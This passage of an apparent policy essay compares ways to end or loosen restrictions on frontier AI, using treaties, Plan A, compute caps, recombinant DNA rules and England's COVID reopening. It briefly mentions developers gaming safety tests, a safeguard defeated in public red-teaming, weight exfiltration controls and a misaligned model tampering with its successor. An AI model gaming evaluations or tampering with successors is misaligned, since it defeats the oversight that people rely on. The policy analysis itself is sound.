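| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, ending the treaty for everyone | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
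| START, on long-range nuclear weapons (1991) | 15 years, renewable | Six months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, on climate (2015) | No end date | One year, after three years in force | United States, twice |

The table corrects two errors in Finke's survey. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not six. Japan ended the Washington treaty by giving notice in December 1934, less than 13 years after signing, not at the end of a 24-year period.

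The nuclear and biological treaties in the table let a country withdraw when it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Other countries may reject its reasons, and many still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Even a treaty with no exit clause can end. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the members can end one by unanimous consent, and in rare cases a country may invoke an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks such a change might occur for an AI treaty if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

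Arms treaties lack criteria for success, probably because no discovery is likely to make nuclear weapons harmless. Alignment research might make advanced AI safe, so such criteria would be more useful in an AI treaty, but its drafters would have no precedent to follow.

### Four tests for a condition

Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition. The first is accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when interested parties try to manipulate it. The second is verifiability, or whether all signatories can tell from evidence they trust that the condition has been met. The third is how well the condition preserves a country's sovereignty by leaving it a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. The fourth is precedent, because governments will trust a condition more if it has worked in earlier treaties.

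Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect AI to bring large economic gains. Stronger fear would make the other three tests matter less. Larger expected gains would also favour accuracy, because a cap that outlasted the danger would cost more.

The paper then rates seven types of condition.

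| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
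| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they illustrate the problem. The four types that are easy to verify measure something other than safety. A worldwide project, for example, would let its members balance safety against speed without racing each other, but they would still have to decide when it was safe to go further. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the restriction in force by staying out.

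Progress in preparedness is the only type rated high for accuracy. Finke uses the term for both safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI, such as cyberattacks and lost jobs, and admits that how to measure it is an open problem. One option is a council of experts that estimates the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. The agreement would end once it no longer substantially reduced that chance. (The paper says it would end when it does make catastrophe substantially less likely, which must be a slip.) Governments would hesitate to let the council decide for them, since they might be more or less cautious than the council, or worry more about unemployment than about rogue AI.

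The council could instead judge narrower questions. Governments might list technical problems that researchers have to solve first, as the Millennium Prize Problems do for mathematics. They might require mathematical proof that a system obeys certain rules, or a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its outputs. They could also require a model to withstand a set period of attack by paid testers. Finke describes a similar trial, in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system designed to block harmful outputs. No tester got past it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people defeated the system completely within five days. If the first trial had been a condition for lifting restrictions, governments might have loosened a cap based on a result that did not hold up in public testing.

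### What a quiet record shows

The simplest condition seems to be that no serious incidents have occurred. The ten governments in the earlier example remove the cap because they have gone two years without one.

Incidents are hard to count. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Governments could not get the total to zero, so they would have to agree on which incidents count as serious. They would also have to decide whether the AI system or its user caused the harm. Finke points out that someone could stage an incident to keep the cap in place. A developer could also hide one to get the cap lifted.

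An accurate count showing no serious incidents would still be weak evidence of safety, even for the models in use. If such incidents happened at random, on average once every two years, any given two-year period would have a 37 percent chance of passing without one.

A quiet period is weaker still as evidence about models that the cap forbids. Suppose officials initially think there is a 50 percent chance that models above the cap are dangerous. If they are, smaller models might show early signs of it, so suppose the chance of two quiet years is 80 percent if the larger models are dangerous and 95 percent if they are safe. By Bayes' rule, two quiet years reduce the probability that the larger models are dangerous from 50 percent to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46 percent. If the dangerous ability appears only above the cap, two quiet years are equally likely whether the larger models are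 dangerous or safe, and the probability stays at 50 percent.

An incident would be much more informative. With the same figures, the chance of at least one serious incident is 20 percent if the larger models are dangerous and 5 percent if they are safe, so seeing one would raise the probability of danger from 50 to 80 percent. An incident is therefore a good reason to stop loosening a cap and a sensible trigger for a review, but the absence of incidents is a poor reason to loosen the cap. Finke also calls this absence weak evidence, so the medium rating for accuracy seems too high.

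Officials would learn more by testing larger models under supervision. PauseAI would let regulators approve certain training runs for this purpose, and the draft treaty allows exceptions for safety evaluations. Raising a cap in small steps would also help officials learn, because models at one limit probably resemble those at the next. The ten governments lose this advantage when they most need it, because they go from a cap of 8 × 10²⁷ operations straight to no limit.

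### Measures, gaming and judges

The most serious objection is that there is no agreed measure of safety. Barnett and Scher concede that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems with confidence. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* treats the difficulty of verifying what frontier models can do as the objection that "sinks the pause". Without an agreed measure, companies could fail a test for decades because no evidence could pass it, as Matthew Barnett feared in 2023.

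Supporters of conditions can reply that if nobody can show a system is safe, that is a reason to wait. How strong this reply is depends on how large the danger is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. Anyone who thinks the chance is that high will probably accept decades of delay, while someone who puts it at one in ten thousand will be more concerned about the diseases that better AI might have cured in the meantime. Setting a condition for lifting restrictions does not settle this disagreement, because the two sides will also disagree about how strict the condition should be.

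Governments could try to avoid the problem by banning dangerous abilities directly. Finke's example is an AI that can copy itself without help. Such a ban needs no relaxation condition, because it never applies to systems without the ability. But regulators would need a reliable test for the ability before the model existed, and nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it. This is why most proposals limit computing power instead.

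Companies can also game a condition. Alaga and Schuett cite Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Developers might train models that are still dangerous to pass the tests, or submit one version for testing and release another. They could also misuse a coordinated pause. A leading company might trigger one dishonestly to hold back its rivals, and a company that had fallen behind might want one to catch up.

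Alaga and Schuett recommend keeping the test questions and some of the methods secret, so that developers cannot prepare for them. A trusted auditor could do this within one country. Between rival governments, secrecy would make the results hard to verify, because China is unlikely to accept a result from a secret American test, or the United States from a Chinese one. The two governments could build the tests jointly, but then both would know the questions and could pass them to their own companies.

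Choosing who decides whether the conditions are met raises similar problems. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty that would pause AI when AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. Such institutes have the expertise, but governments fund many of them and may want a particular answer. Alaga and Schuett worry that politicians will expect a regulator to go easy on industry. A new international inspectorate might favor keeping the restriction, since its staff would lose their jobs if it ended. Developers and their critics also disagree about whether safety cases are a sound basis for deciding how fast AI should advance.

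### Writing the conditions later

To address these difficulties, Finke proposes imposing the restriction now and agreeing later on the conditions for lifting it. The precedent is the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but set no binding limits on any chemical, and the Montreal Protocol added limits in September 1987. Finke would postpone only the conditions for relaxing the limits, because AI moves too fast for governments to leave it unrestricted while they study it. Before agreeing on those conditions, governments could observe how the restriction affected safety research.

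The ozone comparison is encouraging about procedure, but less so about substance. Ozone researchers already had something to measure, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985. Negotiators still had to argue about costs and dates, but they agreed on what quantity to use. AI negotiators would have to find such a quantity during the first stage, and it might not exist.

Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, the signatories would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The signatories would then decide whether to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any country could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

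Only the four-month notice period comes from a calculation. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest project of this kind so far took about four months. If a signatory gave notice on the day construction began, it would be free to exceed the limit just as the outsider's data centre was ready. If it detected the construction two months late, it would have to wait two months after that, although it would already have data centres of its own. Four months is fairly short notice for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in Koremenos and Nau's study of 86 international agreements.

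The draft treaty's 12-month withdrawal period has the opposite purpose. It is meant to slow a departing country down and give the others time to disarm it. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That is an odd example, because Japan ended that treaty as soon as its terms allowed.

Finke does not derive the five-year term or the two-year extension. The ozone negotiators needed about two and a half years to get from the convention to the protocol, so five years may be enough to draft conditions. It is less clear that five years would be enough for the research behind them. A shorter first term would put more pressure on negotiators, but the cap might also lapse sooner.

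If the signatories cannot agree, the agreement will probably lapse. Suppose the organisation proposes its conditions in year four and nine of the ten governments accept them, but the tenth rejects both the conditions and the extension. If both decisions need unanimity, the agreement ends after five years, even though nobody has shown that AI has become any safer. The plan would then work like a sunset clause, although it was meant to make the end of the restriction depend on the level of danger. A government that wanted the cap gone could refuse every proposal and wait. Even if all ten agreed to the extra two years, they could face the same deadlock at the end, and Finke does not say what would happen then.

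Under the draft treaty, a deadlock between the United States and China instead leaves the limits in place. Finke suggests making deadlock less likely by letting a designated group of signatories approve the conditions for everyone. Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, as signed in 1987, similarly allowed two-thirds of the parties voting to adjust the limits for all parties if they accounted for at least half of total consumption. An AI agreement could weight votes by computing power in the same way. But the United States and China have so much computing power that if either refused, the others might be unable to reach half. If the others did outvote one of the two, that country could leave with four months' notice.

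## The case for lasting rules with adjustable limits

Supporters of sunset clauses and of safety conditions expect a restriction to end at some point. Under the third position, the restriction stays in place, and officials loosen it as they gain confidence and tighten it again if they have loosened it too much.

In 2026 people in AI policy began to call this "pacing", which means choosing how fast development goes. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, rejects a pause because developers might have to resume from a worse position than the one they stopped in. Leicht describes three ways to pace development: limit the resources that go into research, require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further, or allow only so much progress in a given period. Leicht thinks governments will need all three, one after another.

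### How biologists loosened their own rules

The closest precedent is recombinant DNA research. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, without setting an end date. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put genes from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria.

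In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned this into detailed guidelines with two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, a sealed building of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment depended on how weak the host bacteria were. At its middle level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines set a level on both scales for each permitted type of experiment and banned six types.

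This design made the rules easy to loosen, because NIH could move one type of experiment down a level without changing the rules for the rest. Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 exempted several classes of experiment. A 1980 revision moved most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* to the lowest level of physical containment, and in 1982 NIH replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review.

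NIH had evidence for these changes. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that adding foreign genes was very unlikely to turn the laboratory strain into an epidemic germ. NIH researchers also tested the risk directly. In a P4 laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The live bacteria did not infect the mice.

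AI regulators would find such a test hard to copy. The biologists could build an example of what they feared inside a containment facility and apply the result to thousands of similar experiments. A test of one AI model is much weaker evidence about the next, more capable one. NIH also enforced its guidelines mainly by threatening to withdraw grants, and private companies followed them voluntarily. Since private companies build nearly all frontier models, an AI regulator would need legal powers that NIH never had.

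### Plan A

The most detailed plan of this kind for AI is Plan A, the main scenario in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not expect governments to follow it. The effects it describes are meant as predictions of what would happen if they did. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes most of the steps.

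In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, and developers stop training new models while the two governments negotiate. Neither trusts the other, so they start by taking joint control of the supply of new chips, finding the existing ones, and moving them into data centres that both sides can inspect. Very few companies design or make advanced chips, and by one estimate inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of the existing ones.

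Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on how capable models may be. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. Companies still train the models and sell access to them, but they must publish their research. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this transparency the main mechanism for deciding the rules, because governments that can see all the research can object to a particular line of work and negotiate a ban on it. An international body, the Consortium, decides which of the published algorithms are too dangerous to use.

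A second limit applies to economic growth. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, report that output in the scenario is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Countries use tradable allowances for computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year. A shared cap also keeps the balance of power stable. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years.

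In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, once models are roughly as capable as the best human experts. They hold it there for some years while these models work on alignment inside guarded data centres, with outside connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the models are aligned, they give the models final authority over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human governments continue to make policy. Superintelligence comes later, and Astral Codex Ten would wait for it until 2100 if the aligned models advised doing so.

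Until the handover, governments can reverse most of these steps. They know where the chips are, and developers do not publish the weights of frontier models, so a government can have a model withdrawn. For the worst case, the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country could quickly seize the other's if the agreement collapsed. Each would then destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them.

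The handover itself would be very hard to reverse, since people would be giving up the means to enforce a change of mind. Plan A therefore still needs a demanding safety condition, but postpones it to the last step, when researchers should have better evidence and more capable help.

### Why the ceiling rises at all

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to leave a ceiling in place indefinitely, even if a government could. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse within a few decades, as the American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons did. A government that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might use them to build dangerously powerful AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually put dangerous models within reach of more people than inspectors could find. Meanwhile, the world would still face other dangers that better AI could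 reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

These reasons all depend on guesses about how long things last. Someone who expects an agreement to last 50 years has less reason to raise the ceiling after three. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario preferred to restrict the chip supply and let algorithms improve, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

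Plan A, by contrast, allows countries to build a great many data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this creates an overhang, because a collapse of the agreement would start a much faster race than if nobody had signed it. How much this matters depends on the risk without a plan. If uncontrolled AI development is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster race can hardly make things worse. If the risk is 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented any sudden jump, the stockpile might create the danger that the plan was meant to prevent. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that the list of banned algorithms is also an overhang, because a country that broke the agreement could start using all of them at once.

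Destroying the chips would remove most of the hardware overhang, but only if each government believed the other would seize or destroy data centres worth trillions of dollars. The published algorithms would remain available in any case.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that an American president could carry it out. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear property claims, and the Senate must consent to a formal treaty. An adjustable regime needs those institutions to cooperate for more than ten years, through several elections, whereas a short emergency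 halt might need their cooperation only once.

### A wait between models

Amodei proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, which is much more modest and which one country could adopt alone. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the proposed length as "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially at its discretion.

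Developers would keep working with their older models during the wait, so a 90-day wait would add less than 90 days to each generation. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of its research. The table shows when it would finish four successive models, with and without a three-month wait.

| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a wait | Delay |
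|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |
| Second | Month 9 | Month 10.5 | 1.5 months |
| Third | Month 10.5 | Month 13.5 | 3 months |
| Fourth | Month 11.25 | Month 15 | 3.75 months |

The delay grows because the company always does its research with an outdated model, which slows the work more when models are improving quickly. If new models did not speed up research, the wait would cause no delay. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly can therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little. The rule would also tend to give the public access to new models before developers used them for research, and to postpone the time when a misaligned model could tamper with its successor.

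The forecasters' own model gives delays of a similar size. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges. Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company that released many small upgrades might avoid much of the delay.

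Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests six months, and AI Futures Project earlier suggested nine. Because the length is easy to change, the rule is a good candidate for a staged wind-down. An agency could shorten the period from nine months to six and then to three, and return to nine if something went wrong. Amodei describes discretion to lengthen the period, so a law would also have to specify who may shorten it and on what evidence.

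### Caps on research compute

A regulator could instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its computing power for this purpose and 19 percent to serve customers. Under a cap of about 20 percent, it could raise the customers' share to 51 percent and move some computing power to safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI abilities by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

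A single rule on how companies divide their computing power can cover everything from a complete halt to free development. If companies must use all of it to serve customers, the rule is in effect a training pause. AI Futures Project suggests starting there in an emergency and then moving to minimum shares, perhaps 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities research. Officials could relax or restore the pause by changing the numbers in an existing rule.

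A percentage cap also loosens by itself. If a company doubles its computing power each year, 15 percent of the total doubles too, and the regulator would have to cut the share to 7.5 percent after a year to hold research steady. Westover's alternative is to set the limit at a fixed amount, such as a tenth of what a company was spending on computing power at the end of 2026. If the regulator then does nothing, the rule stays as strict as it was at the start, at least as measured in spending.

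Either kind of cap depends on knowing how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a waiting period needs regular reports on computing power, checked by outside auditors, because a company could break almost any limit on research by using unmonitored chips. The auditors would have to distinguish capabilities research from other work, and Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define the boundary crisply. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.

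AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the results of their safety work and most of the code, so that the distinction between safety work and product development matters less. A company that tried to improve its products under the heading of safety would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum safety share would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted or misused it, and rise to 25 percent once the rules worked.

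In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to examine whether a company should take computing power for safety research from capabilities research or from customers. Taking it from capabilities research delays dangerous models and gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for better AI. If better AI would be worth enough to customers, it is better to take the computing power from them. Otherwise, some should come from capabilities research as well. In the main version of the model, taking computing power from customers and using it early for safety research reduces an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, and an assumed 25 percent chance to 14 percent. Cutting capabilities research as well would lower these figures by at most one percentage point.

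Gan's result challenges the idea that a cap helps mainly by slowing research. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so it cannot show what a long slowdown would achieve. Its percentages also depend on how well extra safety research works, which nobody knows.

### Which limit to adjust

A cap on research compute applies whether or not a company's models are dangerous. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company has to convince outside assessors that a model is safe enough before going ahead. This targets the danger itself. In August 2026, AI Futures Project considered a well-run version the ideal system.

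In the group's version, several independent organisations would have the same access to a company as its employees and would estimate the risk of its operations over the coming period. The government would average their estimates and set a ceiling, for example a 1 percent chance per month of AI irreversibly taking over. Even under that ceiling, three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined risk of about 40 percent in 17 months. The group notes that aviation regulators allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but it thinks even 1 percent a month might be extremely difficult to achieve.

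Such a ceiling would reward companies for reducing danger in ways other than slowing down. They could use less efficient methods that leave a model's reasoning readable, or withdraw a model caught trying to influence the training of its successor. A fixed cap would not reward these steps. It would also delay development mostly while models are still relatively weak, although extra time is more useful later, when the risks are greater and AI can help with safety research.

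By November the same group was warning against relying on safety cases for now. Westover argues that nobody can yet show that a highly capable model is safe, so assessors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and might officially approve dangerous models. Acting only once a particular model looks dangerous could also be too late, because slowing down takes time and thieves may already have copied the methods behind the model. Westover concedes that the system could instead hold companies back for too long.

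A cap is also harder for a government to abuse than a safety case requirement. A cap treats every frontier company alike, and anyone who sees the audited figures can tell whether a company has exceeded it. If a government disliked a company, it could have the company's safety case rejected, and the company would find it hard to prove bias. AI Futures Project acknowledges this weakness in its August proposal.

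Leicht finds caps easy to measure but fairly easy to game. A company could generate training data before a cap took effect, or pay an outside firm to produce it and count the work as customer service. AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data, and rely on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations.

The case for starting with caps seems stronger, because regulators can enforce a cap before anyone has worked out how to measure safety. Officials would still need some estimate of danger to decide when to raise it, but a weak safety case can do less harm as one reason for raising a cap from 10 to 15 percent than as the only basis for permitting a new model. If the estimate proves wrong, officials can restore the old cap, though they cannot undo whatever developers trained in the meantime.

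### The federal proposals of 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much control they offer over the pace of AI development.

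The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to an adjustable limit because the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the company in the waiting-period example needs to build four models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release an advanced model, so officials could become stricter or more lenient from one model to the next. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer whose model the government had blocked would seem to have no fixed standard to meet.

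One supporting measure is to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic has begun to do this, and Amodei writes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. The evaluators could supply the evidence for raising or lowering a limit, but their presence does not itself slow anything down.

Amodei would let the government block training as well as releases, through a defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power but expects its judgements to be disputed under any process, because so little is known about how to measure AI risk.

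State laws complicate any later loosening of limits. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Those laws would still protect people if federal officials relaxed a limit too early, but California could also keep its own limit when a federal regulator had good evidence for relaxing the federal one.

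### Whether adjustable rules ever end

Matthew Barnett's fear of a permanent restriction applies more strongly to rules designed to be permanent. People who share this fear disagree with their critics about how easily AI development could recover. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart once investors lost confidence, so a pause would probably lead to a long slump. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of society failing to restart AI development for an extremely long time, because people will not forget such a potentially useful technology.

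Adjustable limits partly avoid this dispute. Under a cap on research compute, companies keep their chips, staff and customers, and may earn more in the short term. Investors could still lose interest if they expected the cap to stay tight, but companies would not have to recover from a complete stop.

The recombinant DNA rules show that limits can be loosened a great deal while the institution that sets them survives. In 1982 the advisory committee behind the guidelines recommended removing the bans but rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. During the 1980s it also began publicly reviewing experiments that put genes into patients. In 1997 NIH took away the committee's power to approve these trials but kept it as an adviser. After a teenager, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, NIH barred researchers from enrolling patients until the committee had finished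 its review. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, renamed it and asked it to advise on new biotechnologies, but the guidelines are still in force.

A follower of Higgs could fairly call this a ratchet, since a committee created to deal with one danger took on another and outlasted the first by decades. Yet the burden on most laboratories fell sharply within six years of the guidelines, without an expiry date or a final declaration of safety. The episode after Gelsinger's death also shows that a standing body can become stricter again after years of loosening. This is a good record for people concerned mainly with the burden of the restriction, but it is less reassuring to those who object to the power existing at all.

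Legislators could meet part of that objection with a sunset clause that makes the agency justify its existence every few years. They could add a transition clause so that a missed renewal vote would not release every developer from the rules overnight.

### Pressure to loosen

If a regulator can change a limit at any time, companies have a constant reason to lobby. A fixed expiry date gives them one large decision to influence, but an adjustable cap lets them ask for a small increase every few months, and each request looks reasonable. Ten successive increases of 25 percent would multiply a cap more than ninefold. AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure risk assessors too, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that resists.

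The biologists' record gives only limited reassurance. Many of the scientists advising NIH worked in the field they were regulating, and companies were starting to see commercial uses for it. At the end of 1978 the government added more members from outside science to the advisory committee, and the rules continued to loosen. As far as anyone knows, this did no harm, because the danger was far smaller than people had feared in 1974. We therefore don't know whether the committee would have resisted colleagues who wanted looser rules if test mice had fallen ill.

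The designers of an AI regime can make its limits harder to loosen than to tighten. The ten governments in the earlier example could let their inspectorate lower the compute cap immediately, but require 60 days' notice, published evidence and seven votes to raise it. They could also set an outer limit that only a new treaty could exceed, so that a series of small increases could not remove the cap. A company would then gain little by persuading a few officials in private. However, four governments could keep the cap low long after the evidence favoured raising it, as Barnett feared. An adjustable system cannot protect equally against raising the cap too soon and keeping it low for too long, so its designers have to decide which error they would find easier to correct.

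## Whether stages can follow the evidence: lifting COVID-19 restrictions

Safety conditions and adjustable limits both rest on the idea that officials can loosen a restriction a little, see what happens, and only then loosen it further. Governments tried this on a very large scale when they lifted COVID-19 restrictions in 2020 and 2021. It works only if the effect of each step is visible before the next one is due, and if officials hold back when the evidence is bad. England did fairly well on both counts in 2021, after doing badly in 2020.

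### England's roadmap

In February 2021, England was in its third national lockdown, and vaccination had begun the previous December. The UK Government's *COVID-19 Response Spring 2021* (2021) divided the reopening into four steps, each with an earliest possible date.

| Step | What reopened | Earliest date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schools, then small outdoor gatherings | 8 and 29 March | 8 and 29 March |
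| 2 | Shops, hairdressers, gyms, outdoor restaurant tables | 12 April | 12 April |
| 3 | Indoor restaurants, cinemas, hotels | 17 May | 17 May |
| 4 | Nightclubs and large events, with no legal limits on social contact | 21 June | 19 July |

The order of reopening reflected both the risk and the value of each activity. Outdoor activities came early because the virus spreads much less in the open air. Schools came first, although they are indoors, because ministers had made classroom teaching a national priority.

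Before each step, the government reviewed the latest data against four tests:

- The vaccination programme is still going well.
- Vaccines are preventing enough deaths and hospital admissions among the people who have had them.
- Infections are not high enough to threaten a surge of patients that hospitals could not sustain.
- No new variant has fundamentally changed the risks.

None of the tests contains a number, so ministers had to judge how well was well enough.

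At least five weeks had to pass between steps, because the effects of each step took about four weeks to show in the data and the government had promised the public and businesses a week's notice of the next. If one step was delayed, the later ones moved back too, so ministers could not make up lost time by shortening the wait.

The first step did not fit this rule, because it came in two parts. To give a week's notice of step 2, ministers had to decide by 5 April, seven days after they had allowed small groups to meet outdoors. The data could not yet have shown the effect of that change, so ministers were relying on the low risk of outdoor meetings.

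The wait mattered most before the last step. Delta, a more transmissible variant, had emerged in March, and on 14 June the UK Government announced a four-week pause. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which reported in 2025, approved of such delays. Its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that the governments of all four UK nations had learned from the earlier lockdowns and delayed their plans so that the vaccination programme would have more time.

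A national infection survey had detected the growth. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England’s roadmap out of lockdown* uses the survey's data to estimate R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1. R was about 1.07 after step 2 and 1.28 after step 3, and it responded to changes in the rules after about eight days.

The same survey was much harder to interpret in March. R rose to 1.39 after schools reopened, then fell to 0.39 after ministers loosened the rules again in the second part of step 1. Schools were breaking up for Easter, which probably explains some of the fall. Officials could therefore learn within weeks whether infections were rising, but could not always tell whether their last step was the cause.

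Ministers took step 4 on 19 July while expecting infections to rise. The UK Government's *Moving to step 4 of the roadmap* warned of more cases, hospital admissions and deaths, but argued that summer was a better time than autumn because schools would be closed, people would be outdoors and hospitals would be less busy. This reasoning was in tension with the government's promise to follow "data, not dates". But the third test concerned pressure on hospitals, and vaccines had made each infection much less likely to put someone there. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry still thought the approach risky. It believes the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well, or if Omicron, the variant that arrived that winter, had been as severe as its predecessors.

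### How long the effects took to appear

The largest early study of the question suggests that a four-week wait was about right. In *The temporal association of introducing and lifting non-pharmaceutical interventions*, Li, Campbell and colleagues examined 131 countries up to July 2020. (Non-pharmaceutical interventions are measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as closing schools.) They divided each country's record into phases in which restrictions stayed the same, 790 in all, and compared R on each of the first 28 days after a change with R on the last day before it.

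When countries introduced a restriction, 60 percent of the greatest fall in R appeared within 8 days. When they lifted one, 60 percent of the greatest rise took 17 days to appear. The difference probably comes from how people behave, since an order to close restaurants empties them overnight, but customers return gradually. A government that lifted a restriction and looked at the data two weeks later would therefore have seen only part of the effect, and might have taken the next step because the rise in R still looked small.

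These are associations across very different countries, and most effects of single measures were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among the liftings, only reopening schools and allowing gatherings of more than ten people had a statistically significant effect, with estimated increases in R ranging from 11 to 25 percent. The study also stops at day 28, so effects that built up more slowly would not appear.

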